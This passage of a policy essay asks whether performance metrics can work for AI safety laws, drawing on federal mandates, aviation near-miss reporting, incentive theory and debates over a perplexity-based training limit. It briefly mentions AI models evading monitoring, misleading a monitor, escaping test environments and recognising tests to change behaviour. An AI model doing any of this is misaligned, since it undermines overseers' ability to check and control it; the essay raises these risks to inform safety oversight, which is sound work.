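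Loss is also hard to compare between companies. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own private code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second company's model looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular distortion.

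Pachocki does not seem to have replied to Kaplan directly, but he had already answered part of the criticism in his essay. He acknowledged there that perplexity misses progress after pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's first and third objections therefore apply most strongly to a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. The two men also disagree less than their exchange makes it seem, because Kaplan would add metrics for a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

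Larsen and colleagues, writing two days before Kaplan, considered similar problems and still supported a limit. They argued that a neutral body could build a shared dataset and that an incomplete limit could lead to a better one. They worried most that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it ended.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, capabilities at a given perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models did overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate may not apply to them, particularly if a limit made them work harder on everything else. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years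 apart, although the models became much more capable. This suggests that a limit might have had little effect during that period. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would probably have more effect now.

The larger problem is who would do the measuring. OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, when it was a private research tool and the company had no reason to distort it. A limit on perplexity would make it a condition for training a valuable new product, so by Goodhart's law, its good record as a research tool is poor evidence of how it would work as a limit. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders proposes outside checks. Kaplan's post, however, suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. They would need access to the training code and data as well as the final score.

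### The answers for developers' own metrics

1. **Did developers produce the documents on time?** Anthropic has kept its policy up to date, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current in December 2026. It also met its goal for testing classifiers almost three months early. But it sets these deadlines itself.

2. **What did the documents cost?** There seems to be no total. Anthropic found that assessing models every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over better ones, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Publishing results has a cost too, because Pachocki's figures show competitors how far OpenAI has got.

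3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** Developers have plenty of tests, but the link between a score and real danger is weak. Even perplexity may be less precise than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text to measure it, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its published curve could be an artefact.

4. **Did decisions change?** Yes, but seldom because a number crossed a line. Inconclusive biology tests led Anthropic to add safeguards, while incidents or judgement led to the pauses. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, so the policy may have influenced rivals more than any single metric did.

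5. **Did outcomes improve?** Nobody can tell. Stronger classifiers have probably made some misuse harder, but there is no public count of the attacks they prevented. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It concluded that this had mostly not happened, partly because its own evidence was too uncertain to convince them.

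## What the cases share and where AI safety differs

The table compares ten mandates and targets on four of the five questions. It leaves out cost because nobody seems to have added it up for any of them.

| Case | Documents on time? | Valid metrics? | Decisions changed? | Outcomes improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRA | Yes | More metrics, of uncertain validity | Some | No good evidence |
| PART | Very nearly | More metrics, some badly flawed | Mainly the president's proposals for small programs | No good evidence |
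| 2010 Modernization Act | Only some | Little change | Probably, where managers attended reviews | Unknown |
| Veterans' homelessness goal | Usually | Rough but consistent | Yes | Yes, mainly because of housing money |
| 14-day waiting target | Yes | No, clerks entered false dates | Yes, often for the worse | Unknown |
| Factory chemical plans | Probably | Self-reported releases | Yes, at many factories | Yes |
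| New York City hiring audits | Few employers published any | Inconsistent | Some employers dropped their tools | Unknown |
| Federal AI rules | Often not | Few metrics so far | Some agencies paused or retired tools | Too early |
| State laws on frontier AI | Hard to tell | The states prescribe none | No public case | Too early |
| AI developers' own policies | Mostly, on deadlines they set | Many tests, weakly linked to danger | Some, but seldom because of a threshold | Unknown |

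### What the results have in common

Organisations usually produce a document when somebody powerful is waiting for it and can see whether it has arrived. All 24 large agencies met the 1997 deadline for strategic plans while Congress was preparing to grade them. Compliance was much worse with New York's hiring audits, because employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them. It was also much worse with agencies' AI plans in 2025, which nobody in Congress seems to have followed up on.

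Decisions changed most where people had something to lose, such as a small program's budget, a manager's bonus or an AI tool that the agency would have to switch off. But they also had a reason to change dates or labels to avoid the loss. The best exception to the need for such stakes is the data-driven review, which probably increased the use of metrics even though no money was at stake, because managers had to explain their figures to their superiors.

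Outcomes clearly improved in only two of the ten cases, and in both the organisation had a resource or incentive besides the mandate. VA had housing vouchers, and factories could save money by buying fewer chemicals. These were also the only two cases where researchers had a comparison group. Some of the other mandates may have worked without anybody being able to show it, so the true success rate is probably higher than two out of ten.

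### Which tasks suit a metric

The political scientist James Q. Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy* offers a way to explain such differences. It sorts government tasks into four types by whether managers can observe their outputs, including the daily work of staff, and their outcomes. *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship* (Tavich, 2017) applies these types to New Zealand's social development ministry. Paying income support to older people is a production task, because both the payments and their effects are visible. Policy advice is a procedural task, because ministers receive the advice but nobody can be sure what it achieves. Helping people off benefits is a craft task, in which staff use a lot of discretion but the ministry can see whether clients become more independent. Child protection is a coping task, because both the work and its effects are hard to observe.

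The table below applies the same types to earlier cases and to AI safety. The placements are rough.

| Type | Outputs observable? | Outcomes observable? | Earlier case | AI safety task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Housing homeless veterans | Blocking known ways around a model's filters |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Auditing hiring software | Testing a model for dangerous abilities |
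| Craft | No | Yes | Finding ways to use fewer chemicals | Keeping a model inside its test environment |
| Coping | No | No | Independently reviewing an AI's advice on job applicants | Deciding whether the evidence justifies a release |

Both cases with clear improvements involve tasks with observable outcomes. That fits Wilson's scheme, though the fit is partly circular, because nobody can document an improvement they can't observe. Phoenix shows that observability isn't enough. Booking appointments looks like a production task, but the clerks who booked them also recorded the result.

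Much of the work against catastrophic AI risk consists of procedural or coping tasks. A state can check that a developer ran its tests, but not how many disasters the tests prevented. Containing a model is a craft task only if someone notices when it escapes. Otherwise it is a coping task.

It can help to measure what Tavich calls intermediate outcomes, which appear sooner and are easier to observe than ultimate ones. Anthropic did this when it compared how well its own staff and outside testers found weaknesses in its classifiers. The comparison gives some idea of how good the company is at finding weaknesses, but not of whether the classifiers have stopped anyone from building a weapon.

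Wilson advised using his typology "with caution", and Tavich found that some tasks don't fit it neatly. Preventing benefit fraud, for example, takes more discretion than paying benefits. Research on foreign aid still supports the basic idea. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance* summarises a study of more than 14,000 aid projects over 40 years. Tighter control was associated with better results when agencies built roads or delivered medicines, but less so when success depended on judgement.

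According to the same summary, the US Agency for International Development measures some training projects by counting the people trained. This gives staff a reason to enroll people whether or not they will ever use the skill. A law that counted the safety tests a developer had run would have the same weakness.

Research on Ghana's civil service suggests something similar. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* covers more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organisations and finds that better-managed organisations completed more of them, though the link varied with the kind of management practice. In an earlier version, *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (2018), Rasul, Rogger and Williams warned that stronger incentives and monitoring may backfire in some organisations. These findings are correlations, and some managers may have tightened control because the work was already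 going badly.

### When a measured task crowds out an unmeasured one

Even an accurate metric can do harm if it covers only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows why with a model of a worker who divides her effort among several tasks.

Suppose a safety engineer works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 hours running a standard set of tests and 20 looking for dangers that the tests miss. Her employer can count the tests but can't measure the search, so it adds a bonus:

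pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × hours spent on tests

In the simplest version of the model, an hour of either task is equally tiring. Without a bonus, she has no reason to favour one task and can divide her time as her employer asks. With any bonus for the tests, she earns more for each hour she moves to them from the search, so she spends all her time on the tests. If both tasks are essential, safety might depend on the product of the hours spent on each, which would fall from 20 × 20 = 400 to 40 × 0 = 0. It would still be zero if she worked 50 hours because of the bonus.

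Real engineers care about their work, so the shift would be smaller. But the example shows why the harm doesn't depend on dishonesty or bad data. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that an employer should reward a task less strongly when it is hard to measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. A fixed wage can be best even if the employer can measure one task well. Their main example is the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

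One remedy is to split up the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI developer could have one team run the tests promised in its framework and another look for unlisted dangers, with no target to meet.

The more serious competition at an AI developer is probably between safety and the product. Revenue and release dates are easy to measure, and shareholders reward them. Dropping a flawed safety metric would leave those rewards in place, so an imperfect metric may be better than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. An agreed limit on training, such as the one Pachocki proposed, could encourage safety work by making it less profitable to race ahead.

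### Why years without a disaster prove little

An obvious outcome metric for catastrophic risk is the number of catastrophes, but a count of zero is compatible with a wide range of risks. Small medical trials have the same problem when no patient suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for the highest risk that is still consistent with such a result:

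highest risk = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here n is the number of independent observations, and α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. If one observation is one developer operating for one year, ten developer-years without a disaster give 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, so the record is consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 26 percent per developer. At that risk, ten developer-years would pass without a disaster about 5 percent of the time.

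| Developer-years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk still consistent at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. But ten developers would need 30 years without a disaster to show that the risk was below about 1 percent a year, which is still very high for a catastrophe.

It would be just as hard to tell whether a law had worked. If a law halved each developer's yearly risk from 10 to 5 percent, the chance of ten clean developer-years would rise from 35 to 60 percent. A clean record would be somewhat more likely under an effective law than under a useless one, but common under both.

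The real position is worse, because developer-years aren't independent. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may exist in others, and models change so often that last year's record is weak evidence about next year's risk. Incidents can also go undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking, for any count of zero, how thoroughly people looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For AI, a thorough search would have to include incidents that a model or its developer had reason to hide.

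### What aviation learned from near misses

Regulators can get more data by collecting near misses, events that could have become disasters. After an airliner accident in December 1974, US investigators recommended a system for reporting unsafe conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a program the next year, which NASA developed into a confidential, voluntary system. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* says that reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots.

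That rise probably happened because people became more willing to report. It doesn't mean that flying became ten times more dangerous. The number of reported AI incidents could likewise rise after a good reporting law, and a government that treated the increase as failure would discourage the reports it needed. Near misses are therefore more useful to investigate than to count as a measure of performance.

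People who report incidents also need to trust the system. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that voluntary reporting works only if aviation staff believe a report will bring a meaningful response. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes NASA's system as non-punitive, although its protections exclude criminal acts and accidents. California's system for AI gives developers less reassurance, because the state can share their reports with other agencies. A developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to interpret "critical safety incident" narrowly.

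The evidence that near misses make airlines safer is mixed. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to study whether airlines could keep improving once accidents had become rare. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they learned from near misses only when there were obvious signs of risk, such as a fire on board, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). The near miss had to be of a kind that people already knew could cause accidents, according to a summary from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business. Otherwise, people tend to treat a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened.

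This is discouraging for AI, because no type of AI incident has yet led to the kind of catastrophe these laws are meant to prevent. Developers can still learn from dramatic incidents, as OpenAI's September pause suggests. But they may dismiss an incident in which a model briefly misleads its monitor during routine work, especially if the work turns out well. Someone outside the company should look for patterns in these less dramatic cases, which requires a much broader definition of an incident than the state laws use.

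### How AI developers differ from federal agencies

Profit makes firms respond more strongly than agencies to whatever affects their income. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, compares a Massachusetts driving-licence office with a McDonald's. The restaurant earns more money if it serves customers faster, but the licence office earns nothing extra, and drivers from other areas may come and lengthen its queue. AI developers will therefore probably act quickly on metrics of reliability, which customers care about. But the profit motive makes the prediction worse for catastrophic risk, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, so developers have too little financial reason to pay for expensive safeguards.

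Competition has more mixed effects. Rivals adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, but Anthropic later weakened its commitment to pause, partly because it feared that less careful developers might overtake it. A law that binds all the leading developers should reduce this fear, which is a reason to expect more from a mandate than from voluntary policies. The advantage is small if each developer can still write lenient rules for itself, or if the law doesn't cover important competitors.

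The speed of change in AI is an argument against fixed metrics. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2019) studied more than 9,000 aid projects and found that tight control by headquarters did more harm in unpredictable countries. Targets became less suitable as conditions changed, and field staff had less freedom to act on what they knew. Technical progress differs from political upheaval, but a safety test that saturates in a year creates a similar problem. AI laws let developers revise their frameworks. This suits a fast-moving field better than GPRA's original timetable, but it also lets developers loosen rules they find inconvenient.

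Liability gives developers a stronger reason than agencies have to do what they have promised in writing, but also a reason to promise and publish little, like the New York employers that kept their bias audits private. It is therefore likely to make developers follow their frameworks more closely but write less informative ones. Liability for harm would give developers less reason to write vaguely, but it would come too late for some catastrophes.

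AI developers' metrics should be better than most of those in the early GPRA plans, because developers employ people who specialize in designing measurements, while many agencies before GPRA couldn't tell an output from an outcome. However, the government will find the developers' metrics harder to check. Federal meat inspectors lacked the expertise to judge plants' safety plans, and the gap in expertise between a state emergency office and a frontier AI company is probably much larger.

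The most worrying difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The known remedy for the false waiting times at VA was to have somebody independent collect the data. That won't be enough for AI, because a model may recognise an outside evaluator's test as easily as the developer's. Evaluators would also need evidence that doesn't come from tests. The federal record may therefore make AI safety metrics look more trustworthy than they are.

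### Whether the federal record transfers

The strongest argument against relying on the federal record is that it may reflect constraints on government managers rather than the limits of metrics. According to Wilson, agencies can't keep what they save, have little control over their staff and capital, and must pursue goals that others choose for them. GPRA promised more flexibility but delivered little, so these constraints remained almost unchanged.

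A frontier AI developer can hire a team or delay a product without asking Congress, and its staff already use test results every day to decide how to train models. Extensive rules and measurements also don't necessarily produce empty compliance. McDonald's has a 600-page operations manual with rules for the thickness of its french fries, and its restaurants work well. On this view, surveys of federal managers are a poor basis for predicting how AI developers will behave.

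This argument is persuasive about companies' capacity to act. If an AI company's leaders want to act on a safety metric, they can do so much faster than an agency could. The federal surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often developers will use their metrics.

The argument is weaker about motives. McDonald's measures speed because speed earns money. A company required by law to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others has to pursue somebody else's goal and can't expect to profit from success. In that part of its work, it faces two of Wilson's three limits, although it still controls its staff and money. Employers covered by New York's hiring law were free of such limits, but the law didn't work because many of them used that freedom to avoid the audits.

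Several lessons also don't depend on who owns the organisation. People who record their own results can distort them, and an organisation that decides whether a rule covers it can exempt itself. The multitask problem applies to any employer and the rare-event calculation to any disaster. These lessons should transfer to AI developers, even though the rates at which federal managers used their metrics don't.

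The argument that the record of performance measurement doesn't transfer to AI safety hardly applies to AI mandates that bind federal agencies. Those agencies still have the same budget office and many of the same constraints. Their AI tools are new, but the officials who must choose the metrics, find the staff and answer to Congress are in much the same position as the managers GAO surveyed.
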